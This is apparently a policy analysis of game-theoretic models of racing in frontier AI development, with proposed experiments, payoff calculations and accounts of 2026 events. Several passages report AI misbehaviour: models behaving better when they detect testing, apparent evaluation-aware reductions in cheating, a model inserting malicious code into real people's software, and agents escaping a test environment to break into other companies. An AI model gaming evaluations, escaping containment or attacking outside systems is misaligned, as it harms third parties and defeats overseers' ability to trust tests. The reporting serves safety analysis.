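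These findings come from the recollections of three facilitators who also designed the game, judged the players' actions and helped write the paper. They had written records for only 17 of the 43 games. They had designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, so unsurprisingly, companies often did. In at least 25 games, most players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Strikingly, even they didn't wait, but they had nothing real to lose, and waiting might have meant missing the end of the game.

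### A private setback is not a shared catastrophe

In Fernández Domingos and Han's race, a reckless player can take the prize from a rival but can't cause a disaster that harms both. A player can even avoid the danger by staying slightly behind the leader. In frontier AI, a catastrophe caused by the leader would also harm the developer in second place. The experiment therefore tests only rivalry, and Pham and colleagues' version has the same limitation.

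If a setback instead wiped out both players' earnings, and one Unsafe player was as dangerous as two, a Safe player facing an Unsafe one would expect 2.2 points at the 60 per cent setting and 0.5 at the 90 per cent setting, down from 5.4 at both. To favour playing Safe, a player would need to be at least 71 per cent sure that the rival would do the same at the first setting, up from 68 per cent, and 12 per cent sure at the second, up from 3 per cent. Sharing the loss makes restraint harder here because a Safe player also loses their earnings when an Unsafe rival causes a setback.

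Most of the threshold experiments, by contrast, have a shared loss but no prize for finishing ahead. Mokos and colleagues rewarded the richest players only if their group failed, and every version of *Port of Mars* had a winner. No published experiment seems to vary a winner's prize and a shared threshold separately.

Such an experiment could test the theory in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025). Each player chooses how loosely to restrict a technology, with a higher x meaning looser restrictions. If the highest x passes an unknown threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe. Otherwise the players compete for a prize, and each player's probability of winning is their xᵅ divided by the sum of all players' xᵅ. The exponent α measures how decisive an advantage is. Against a single rival, a player who chooses twice the rival's x wins 67 per cent of the time at α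 = 1 and 99.9 per cent at α = 10.

In any equilibrium where nobody randomises, all players choose the same x, because anyone more careful than the least careful player gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer. For the same reason, everyone dropping all restrictions is always an equilibrium. Whether a safer equilibrium exists depends on the player who values the prize most.

For example, suppose the prize is worth a tenth as much as avoiding the catastrophe, players can choose any x up to 100, and the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 10 to 110. At α = 1, two players can both stay at 10, which carries no risk. At α = 10, their safest equilibrium is about 21, which carries an 11 per cent risk of catastrophe. With five players and the same α, the safest equilibrium is about 18, and the risk is 8 per cent. Extra rivals usually make the race more dangerous in *Racing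 to the Precipice*, where only the winner's precautions matter. In Polborn's model, any player can cause the catastrophe, and a small increase in x is less likely to win the prize when there are many rivals.

### An experiment that could separate the models

Groups of five could play ten rounds in which each player makes either a fast or a slow move. Each fast move earns 40p. If the group's fast moves stay within a certain limit, one player wins a £20 prize. If they exceed it, nobody wins the prize and every player loses a £4 deposit.

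In a lottery version, each player always has a 20 per cent chance of winning. In a contest version, each fast move adds 2 percentage points to a player's chance and takes half a point from each rival. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* makes a similar comparison in theory, with companies that still choose their own speeds but can't improve their odds by going faster.

If the group passes the limit, each player loses the deposit and a one-in-five chance of £20, together worth about £8. If everyone knows that the limit is 25, nobody gains by making the 26th fast move. If the limit is equally likely to be any whole number from 18 to 32, the 19th fast move adds one-fifteenth to the risk, an expected loss of about 55p. That is more than the 40p the move earns in the lottery but less than the 80p it is worth in the contest. The next table shows where players who care only about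 money could keep the group completely safe.

| Limit on fast moves | Lottery | Contest |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | Possible | Possible |
| 18 to 32 | Possible | Not possible |
| 10 to 40 | Not possible | Not possible |

If rivalry is the main obstacle, contest groups should do worse even when they know the threshold. If uncertainty about the threshold matters more, both kinds of group should fail as the range of possible thresholds widens. In the middle row, the prize alone turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

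Raising the deposit to £12 would test the prediction in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that a larger catastrophe doesn't slow a race. The 19th move would then carry an expected loss of more than £1, so full restraint would become possible in the middle row of the contest. If players raced as much as before, that would support the prediction, particularly if they expected the others to race regardless of their own moves.

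The researchers could find out by asking players what they expect. They could also ask each player to choose a move for two cases, one where all the others move slowly and one where they all move fast. A player in a prisoner's dilemma should move fast in both cases, while a player in an assurance game should do what the others do. In another version, the group could set one speed for everybody, which would remove both the contest and the temptation to leave slowing down to others.

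Researchers could run all of this online. In *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (2026), groups of five recruited through Prolific had to contribute 30 of their 50 tokens to prevent a fictional flood. An experiment would need roughly 25 groups of five for each combination of prize and limit to reliably detect a fall in the success rate from 80 to 40 per cent. The six combinations in the table would require about 750 people, compared with the 471 whom Fernández Domingos and Han recruited.

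## Which model fits frontier AI

The arms-race model fits best if the winner takes most of the prize and one developer's restraint hardly lowers the risk. The assurance model fits only if developers fear a catastrophe more than they want to win and can tell whether their rivals are holding back. In the threshold model, the danger begins at some point, and developers can cooperate only if they know roughly where that point is. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 bears on each condition, but much of it consists of forecasts and of statements by people with a stake in the outcome.

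### How large and exclusive the prize is

The commercial prize is very large. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was preparing to go public and citing a potential market of $30 trillion. That figure was meant for investors, and several companies could share such a market.

It is much less clear that the prize goes to one winner. Karpf judged that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI by September 2026, after two profitable quarters in a row, but OpenAI kept competing. Investors also seem unworried by short delays. When Anthropic announced in November that it would slow parts of its work, its shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. If investors had expected the delay to cost the company its lead, the price should have fallen. But this was one morning's trading, and investors may have thought the delay trivial or hoped for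 a law that would slow rivals too.

For states, the prize is power over other states, which has no market price. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the head of Anthropic rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Roussel and colleagues quote a similar warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that a one-sided moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. The institute cited Alibaba, a Chinese company whose chief executive had announced a plan for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. Neither statement shows that finishing first would be decisive.

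### How much risk one developer's restraint removes

A developer can stop one part of its work and lose very little speed. Anthropic put off pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model until at least January 2027 (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that this will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland (2026) gives this estimate in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* but thinks it is slightly too low.

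A waiting period that temporarily bars a company from using a new model for AI research has a larger effect. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the AI Futures Project's model, so their figures are not independent of Lifland's.

| Wait after each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
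|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

Researchers wait again with every new model, so the total delay can be longer than a single wait. The total stays modest because they keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would slow down too, because they would have worse algorithms to steal and weaker American models to distil (that is, to use as a source of answers for training their own models). If so, a slowdown by the leader would reduce the risk from its rivals as well as its own, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the leader's slowdown protects everyone until the follower catches up.

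Recent accidents suggest that the danger is partly shared by all developers and partly specific to each. In September, Amodei described an incident at OpenAI in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, and said that similar but milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Each company's systems can evidently misbehave on their own, so each additional competitor adds risk. But the incidents' similarity points to a gap in knowledge that no single company can close by being careful, and such a gap favours the assurance model.

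### Where the danger begins

AI companies publish safety frameworks that name levels of capability that call for stronger safeguards. In 2025, these frameworks set different levels for AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set its "High" level at a model as useful as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set a level at the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set one at the ability to replace a whole research team at similar cost. These levels mark when a company promises to take more care, but a catastrophe could become possible before or after AI reaches any of them.

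It can also be hard to tell whether a model has crossed such a line. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, for biological, cyber and autonomy risks. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) flatly rejects Anthropic's account of one of the autonomy risks.

Experts' estimates of the overall risk vary widely.

| Source | Estimate | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | 75% | Catastrophe if companies develop at full speed |
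| Ryan Greenblatt, 2025 | 75% | Rapid development with almost no safety effort |
| Samotsvety Forecasting, 2022 | 25% | Takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 |
| Surveys of AI researchers | 5 to 10% (medians) | Catastrophic outcomes from AI in general |

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* draws on all four sources. Their risk estimates vary partly because the higher ones assume a race and the lower ones don't. None of the estimates shows where a threshold lies. Two people could both put the risk at 25 per cent, one because they think the danger probably begins far above any likely capability, the other because they think it has already begun but is small.

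Estimates of how much delay safety requires are closer to what the threshold model needs. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. They are aiming at different levels of safety, but they also disagree about how hard the problem is. Amodei writes in a later essay that the right choices can make the risks very small, and Lifland doesn't believe researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence.

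Two critics of pacing compare AI development to driving towards a cliff. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises rules that stop a company only when it can't convince auditors that a model is safe. Westover argues that a driver should brake early even if the edge is in plain view, because the brakes may be weaker than expected. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, puts the driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and says that slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour is not enough. Slowing down in fog only postpones the fall unless the driver uses the extra time to find the edge.

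Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes the ability to find the threshold (risk evaluation) from the ability to stop (capability restraint). In the threshold model the two are linked, because rivals who can't locate the threshold have less reason to stop.

### Whether tests can give early warning

In Hurlstone and colleagues' experiment, a precise warning halfway through the game made players pay more. AI developers would have to get their warnings from tests, which can be misleading if a model behaves better when it detects signs of testing.

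The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, examined an early version of Mythos 5.2 before its release. In 96 per cent of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (UK AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The institute also found that several of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving AI system are weakening, some of them faster than its researchers expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

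A model that suspects it is being tested might still behave as it otherwise would. Anthropic looked inside its models for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. It found them in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company doesn't report how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

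One small experiment suggests that the change can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of attempts at a task that invited cheating. When the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, it cheated in 7 per cent. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of attempts without it and 53 per cent with it. The researcher spent only a couple of days on the work, used a single task for this comparison and calls the result tentative.

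Better test results are therefore hard to interpret. Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about why newer models behave better. Newer models may be better trained or more aware that they are being tested, and either would produce the same scores.

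Bad results are more informative. During an AISI test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into software belonging to real people unconnected with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in cases where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model believes nothing is real.

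Tests are therefore more reliable for showing that developers have gone too far than for showing how far they can safely go. The warning may also come late. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) observes that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing a system, so a test just before release can miss them.

### How well developers see each other's progress

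Anyone can test a released model, but rivals can't easily see what a company has built but not released. This hidden lag makes pacing harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

Developers' effort is also hard to see. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power and let an independent auditor check the figures. In its example, a company uses 64 per cent for capability research, 19 per cent for serving customers and 4 per cent for research that doesn't improve capabilities. Rivals would then know how fast a company is trying to go and whether it is keeping to a limit.

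Anthropic has begun to work with outside evaluators who have almost the same access as employees. This makes Anthropic easier to check, but an agreement also requires Anthropic to know what its rivals are doing, and the arrangement doesn't provide that information.

States can see less of each other's AI development. A government can order its own companies to admit inspectors but has no such power over a foreign rival. The United States and China have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes, but neither country can use it to learn how fast the other is developing AI.

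### Weighing rivalry against shared hazard

Developers may race because they want the prize, or because each considers only part of the danger its speed creates. The economist Li Gan separates these two causes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In Gan's model, three equal companies pass through a takeoff period that starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

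Gan takes several inputs from a worked example by Lifland and colleagues. At full speed, the takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. The risk is 40 per cent if outsiders assess it and the government caps it. Gan uses this second figure to set how quickly safety research reduces the danger. A year of research at the full-speed level of effort cuts the hazard at every later stage by about 64 per cent.

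Gan assumes the rest, including that computing power doubles every six months, that the prize makes up half of everything the companies have at stake, and that a racing company puts half of its computing power into capability research. Gan then makes the contest for the prize just strong enough that companies choose to put in that half. As a result, a year's head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5, so a company one year ahead of two equally matched rivals wins the prize 55 per cent of the time.

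Now suppose that a company considers taking one month longer:

1. The delay costs it 0.25 per cent of its stake because rewards come later.
2. It costs another 2.5 per cent because the company's chance of winning the prize falls. The total is 2.75 per cent.
3. If the company slows down alone, only its own third of the hazard falls. The delay is worthwhile only if a month's delay by all three companies would cut total hazard by at least three times 2.75, or 8.25 per cent.

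In symbols, the required cut is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of companies, r the monthly discount rate (0.25 per cent), κ the strength of the contest (0.075) and π the prize's share of the total stake (0.5). Under a common rule, all three slow down together, nobody loses ground and the whole hazard falls. A month is then worth taking if it cuts the hazard by only 0.25 per cent, one thirty-third as much.

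| Case | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each counts all the hazard it adds, but the contest remains | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest: speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

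The 37 months follow from Gan's formula, and the other figures are Gan's own. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 per cent, which closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If the companies first count all the hazard they add, the risk falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39 per cent of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65 per cent of the gap. The order matters because the two causes multiply. A company that counts only a third of the hazard gives three times as much weight to everything it gains from speed, including better odds of the prize.

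These shares fall if the danger is smaller. Gan repeats the calculation with a 25 per cent risk at full speed.

| Contest's share of the gap | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Contest removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average | 65% | 44% |

At a 15 per cent risk, removing the contest first closes only 35 per cent of the gap, and at about 11.8 per cent it closes none. Below that level, impatience and neglect of the shared hazard alone would make companies race at the assumed speed, even if a lottery decided who got the prize. At the surveys' medians of 5 to 10 per cent, the problem is therefore mainly a neglected public good, while at 75 per cent it is mainly a contest.

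### What the calculation leaves out

All of these results rest on judgments about a scenario, as Gan says. No data show that the danger is 75 per cent or that half the value at stake goes to the winner. The results are also very sensitive to these judgments. If the contest were half as decisive, companies would put 8 per cent of their computing power into capability research and the risk would be 49 per cent. If it were twice as decisive, they would put in 95 per cent, the most the model allows, and the risk would be 81 per cent. With a takeoff shorter than about 13 months, companies would not choose 50 per cent at any strength of contest.

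A more basic problem is that the model attributes to rivalry any speed that the other causes don't explain. It assumes that companies know the true hazard. Real companies may race because they think the danger is small, and the calculation would then count the effect of their optimism as an effect of rivalry.

Gan's assumptions also favour the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each company can choose only between the racing speed and the common rule's speed, and mutual restraint is worth 100 to each. By Gan's formulas, a company that races alone gets 141, each gets 30 if all three race, and a company that holds back while both rivals race gets 21. With a prize of the assumed size, the model could hardly have produced an assurance game, because the three companies' hazards are simply added together. Conitzer's game with additive damage has the same property. If one reckless company could ruin the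 others' efforts, restraint would depend much more on trust.

The model also has no threshold. The hazard accumulates throughout the takeoff, with about three quarters of it in the last three months at full speed. The calculation can therefore compare rivalry with neglect of a shared hazard, but it can't measure the harm from not knowing where a threshold is.

In the model, if every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each company's research would speed up all of them. The companies would then slow to the pace of the common rule without any agreement. Gan warns that real publication is delayed, leaves some research private and also helps foreign rivals.

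### Players who disagree about the risk

Developers who estimate the risks differently can be playing different games. In the earlier example of two developers, the prize is 1, the loss is 4, and the risk is 15 per cent if one races and 20 per cent if both do. In this version, one developer accepts these probabilities and the other thinks they are ten times too high.

| Choice | Payoff as the worried developer sees it | Payoff as the sceptic sees it |
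|---|---|---|
| Race while the rival restrains | 0.25 | 0.925 |
| Both restrain | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both race | −0.40 | 0.41 |
| Restrain while the rival races | −0.60 | −0.06 |

The worried developer is in an assurance game and would match its rival's restraint. The sceptic is in a prisoner's dilemma and races whatever its rival does, so the worried developer races too. Verification doesn't help, because it would confirm that the sceptic is racing. If the loss were 10 instead of 4, the worried developer would hold back even though the sceptic would still race. The sceptic would match restraint only if it put the loss above about 32.

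People who discuss pacing disagree in this way. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported Amodei's call to slow down in September 2026, but Fudenberg and Koh also cite critics who say that government intervention might mainly protect the profits of established companies. A leader who suspects this motive will treat a rival's warning as a commercial tactic. People who share the worry can also disagree about whether to pause. Amodei considers a pause undesirable, while Lifland wants one as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate with China.

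In a poll that Roussel and colleagues cite, 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Like the earlier polls, it doesn't measure how the US government weighs the danger of superintelligence against losing the race.

### Companies and states

Companies in one country have a better chance of cooperating than states, since one government can bind them all and a company that falls behind can stay in business. Restraint may also bring commercial rewards. Amodei says that many people have joined Anthropic because of its safety practices, and that rivals became more interested in those practices after losing recruits to it. Anthropic has an interest in this account, but if it is right, careful companies recover part of what they give up.

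Amodei's September plan treats companies and states differently. Companies would admit evaluators. Democratic countries would then set common limits on speed and seek agreements with authoritarian states to the extent that those agreements could be verified.

The competition between states also limits what companies can agree on. American companies could slow down together for about as long as the United States is ahead of China, plus any time gained because China would have less to copy. Lifland thinks this lead is far too short for the many years of slowdown he considers necessary. A law that solved the companies' prisoner's dilemma would then leave the harder problem between the two countries unsolved.

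### How well each model fits

The arms-race model is most convincing for two states that expect a decisive prize and can't check on each other. It also has some support as a model of companies, since one company's delay seems to gain so little time and, on Gan's figures, racing is the better choice whatever rivals do. Anthropic's steps involve too little sacrifice to refute it. Company leaders' calls for common limits don't refute it either, because players in a prisoner's dilemma want rules that bind everyone. Such calls do count against deadlock, in which the players prefer racing to common limits, unless the leaders expect the rules to hold back smaller competitors. The model is weakest where it treats the prize as all or nothing, because companies can lose a lead and win it back.

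An assurance game is most likely to fit a few companies whose leaders describe the same dangers, meet repeatedly and can let evaluators in. The case is stronger if they share much of the danger. One capable developer that denies the risk is enough to undermine the game, however much the others trust each other. Two states could also be in an assurance game, but only if both governments think losing control of AI is much worse than losing the race. Public support for caution doesn't show that they do.

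The threshold model would work best if the danger began with a recognisable event, such as AI building its own successors without human involvement. Developers could then agree to stop short of that point. But Amodei describes self-improvement as a broad spectrum and says it is already under way, which makes it hard to say where the line should be. Tests also fail to locate the line when models recognise that they are being tested.

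Gan's numbers give a rough estimate of the dividing line for three companies, where the dividing line is the loss from a catastrophe divided by what a company gives up for one unit of effort. A company loses 2.75 per cent of its stake for each month it delays, so losing everything is about 36 times as bad. Dividing that by three gives the uncertainty the companies can tolerate in the joint delay that safety requires, about 12 months. If speed didn't affect who won the prize, a company would lose only 0.25 per cent per month, and the companies could tolerate an uncertainty of about 11 years. Estimates of the necessary delay run from a year or two to many years, which is probably too wide a range for companies competing for the prize but might be narrow enough for companies that aren't. A company that also counted the harm to everyone else could tolerate more uncertainty.

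## What coordination each model predicts, and what has happened

| Model | Outcome without intervention | Non-binding pledges | Verification | Enforcement needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | Every developer races | Developers make them and break them | Not enough alone, but lets rivals threaten to resume racing | Penalties, or one rule that binds everyone |
| Assurance game | All race or all hold back, depending on what they expect | Help only if rivals believe them | Can be enough alone | Little or none |
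| Known threshold | Enough effort, or almost none | Settle who does how much | Reveals a shortfall while others can still make it up | Little, because missing the threshold hurts everyone |
| Uncertain threshold | Some cheap effort, but too little for safety | Developers promise more than they deliver | Reveals a shortfall, but not where the danger begins | Penalties, as in an arms race |

The row for a known threshold applies when each developer would lose much more from a catastrophe than from contributing its share of the effort. The last row applies when the range of possible thresholds is too wide for full cooperation to be an equilibrium.

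In an assurance game, a rival learns little from a pledge alone. A developer that means to hold back wants its rival to hold back too, but so does one that means to race, because it does better against a restrained rival than against another racer. Both would therefore make the same pledge. A pledge is more informative if it comes with something that a developer planning to cheat would avoid, such as admitting inspectors. When the threshold is known, pledges also help divide up the work, and players in Magdeburg who knew the threshold nearly always kept theirs.

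### What each instrument changes

The earlier two-developer example is a prisoner's dilemma at L = 1, where a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good. The next table shows how four instruments would change the payoffs for racing alone (T), mutual restraint (R), mutual racing (P) and restraint against a racing rival (S).

| Instrument | T | R | P | S | Confidence in the rival needed for restraint |
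|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.15 | Racing always pays |
| Rival notices a breach a quarter of the way through the race | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 33% |
| Penalty of 0.4 that only a restrained rival imposes | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.15 | 64% |
| Penalty of 0.4 that an outside authority imposes | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.20 | −0.15 | None |
| Threat of sabotage that works half the time | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 20% |

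Three of the instruments turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which the developers still need some trust. Only the outside authority removes that need. Liability and prize-sharing, which Tan proposes, also work by making it less attractive to come first.

### Shared information about internal models

The second row assumes that payoffs build up evenly during the race and that the restrained developer starts racing as soon as it notices a breach. Early detection limits the time the cheat spends ahead of a restrained rival to a quarter of the race, which lowers the cheat's payoff (T) and raises the rival's (S). Cheating is no longer worthwhile if the rival notices before 60 per cent of the race is over.

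The embedded evaluators that Anthropic has let in could give rivals this early notice if they reported to other companies as well as to the public. The calculation fails if a few weeks of secret racing are enough to win, because rivals would then respond too late.

The main objection is that the same information can help a lagging company learn which methods work and can lead close rivals to cut corners, as in *Racing to the Precipice*. Even if an evaluator reported only on compliance, rivals would have to trust someone who works inside another company's offices.

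### A common speed limit

A speed limit that binds everyone removes the two outcomes in which one developer races alone. The developers then choose between mutual restraint, worth 0.50 to each, and mutual racing, worth 0.20 to each. They no longer need to trust each other, as long as someone enforces the limit.

In September, Amodei proposed common limits on "the rate of unchecked AI progress" for companies in democratic countries. He conceded that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Competition law normally forbids rivals from agreeing on how much they will produce, and an agreement on how fast to improve a product can look similar. In November, he went further and outlined a law with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the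 next one.

A limit can also keep the competitors in their current order. Suppose a laggard would have a 50 per cent chance of winning an open race but only a 10 per cent chance if everyone had to keep to the same speed. With L = 1, it expects 0.20 from the race and 0.10 from the limit, so it opposes the limit even if it agrees with the leader about the danger. It would support the limit only if its chance of winning under it were above 20 per cent. At L = 4, mutual racing has an expected value of −0.40, so even a laggard with no chance of winning under the limit would prefer it. Opposition from smaller companies is therefore weak evidence about how dangerous they think AI is.

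An American limit also can't bind Chinese companies, and American companies will comply less willingly as those rivals catch up.

### A fixed line where nature offers none

When nobody knows where the danger begins, developers can agree on a line of their own and a penalty for crossing it. The line might be a level of capability, an amount of computing power or a type of experiment. It doesn't have to match the true threshold, as long as each developer knows exactly what will happen if they cross it.

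Barrett and Dannenberg's laboratory game shows how large the penalty would have to be. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 units, a player who holds back one unit saves €0.95 and adds only €0.15 to the expected loss. A fine of €0.80 for each missing unit would make full cooperation an equilibrium, but players would still have to trust each other, because holding back remains the better choice for someone who expects the rest to contribute nothing. With a fine of €0.95, supplying every unit is at least as good as holding back, whatever the others do. Both fines are small compared with the €15 loss from a catastrophe because they only need to cover the cost of one more unit.

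The objection to such a line is that developers will aim for it rather than for safety. If a rule limits computing power, they will look for better algorithms. If it limits test scores, a model that recognises the test can make the scores meaningless. A line in the wrong place could also make a dangerous level look officially acceptable, much as players in Hurlstone and colleagues' experiment were drawn to the midpoint of the range. Governments would have to move the line as safety research advanced, and companies would lobby over every change.

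### Penalties on outsiders

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its members also agreed to ban imports of these chemicals from countries that didn't join. Those countries therefore lost part of their market, and they lost more as membership grew. Barrett contrasts this with climate treaties, which have tried to hold countries to targets without giving them a similar reason to join.

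The third row of the table has the same structure. A racing developer incurs the penalty only if its rival is a member of the agreement and imposes it. If both stay outside, neither incurs it, so P remains at 0.20. The penalty turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game once it exceeds 0.20, the amount a developer gains by racing against a restrained rival. With a penalty of 0.4, a developer must still be 64 per cent sure that its rival will join before restraint is the better choice. If an outside authority imposed the same penalty on every racer, restraint would be better whatever the rival did. Since no such authority exists for states, a trade penalty needs enough founding members to make joining attractive to the rest.

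For frontier AI, members could withhold advanced chips, cloud computing or access to their markets. The United States already restricts chip exports to China, but these restrictions differ from the protocol's trade ban, which a country could escape by joining. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". If China would lose the chips whether it raced or not, the controls might slow it down, but they would give it no reason to slow down voluntarily. The controls could still make restraint easier for American companies by lengthening their lead.

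Even a conditional penalty might be too small. Substitutes for the ozone-destroying chemicals became available, and no country expected to dominate the world by continuing to make them. A state that expects a decisive prize from AI may accept a large loss of trade to get it. It may also retaliate, so the members have to value the agreement enough to endure the retaliation.

### The threat of sabotage

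Hendrycks and colleagues call deterrence by sabotage Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could range from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Fudenberg and Koh also mention a 2026 proposal by the AI Futures Project to use threats of sabotage to sustain cooperation between the United States and China.

In the last row of the table, a restrained state attacks a rival that races alone. The attack works half the time. When it works, it destroys equipment worth 0.4 to the racer and returns both states to mutual restraint. This lowers T from 0.70 to 0.40. It also raises S to nearly 0.18, because the restrained state has a chance of stopping a race it would otherwise lose. The damage is necessary for deterrence. Without it, the racer could do no worse than the 0.50 it had before, so it would lose nothing by trying.

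The threat also has to be believable. The restrained state gets −0.15 if it leaves the racer alone and an average of 0.175, before any retaliation, if it attacks. It will attack only if it expects to lose less than the difference, 0.325, from retaliation. It would lose far more than that in a war with a nuclear power, which is the weakness that Rendall and colleagues identify. A larger catastrophe makes the threat somewhat more believable, because at L = 4 the attacker would accept a loss of up to 0.55. But it would also make a nervous government quicker to attack a project it had misunderstood. From the outside, a large data centre that runs safety research looks much like one that trains a stronger model.

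### The July letter and the September call

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its own training, according to Axios. He later said on a podcast that developers might have to pace AI so that society had time to adapt.

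A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories included senior executives. MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) quotes their request that the US government support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. These tools would be ready if a slowdown became necessary, but the signatories did not ask for one.

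OpenAI supported the letter as a company. Its statement, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future". Signing in July did not slow any company down, and a developer in any of the models could agree to this position. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would want tools that could one day bind its rivals, while in an assurance game it would want tools that could one day show it what its rivals are doing.

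In his September essay, Amodei called for a slowdown. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of misaligned agents could do. But he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the embedded evaluators. It made any limits on speed depend on coordination, which Amodei said would give developers time without sacrificing commercial advantage or the American lead.

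Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon supported the call. Their support is consistent with a prisoner's dilemma, in which players want rules that bind everyone. So is Anthropic's earlier argument against acting alone. A commentary on Amodei's essay quotes the company's view that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that is missing. But a leader in an assurance game would say the same things if it doubted that its rivals would cooperate.

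### The White House Accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. They were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls:

1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and tries to keep them from breaking into other systems.
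2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the work and receives the auditors' reports.

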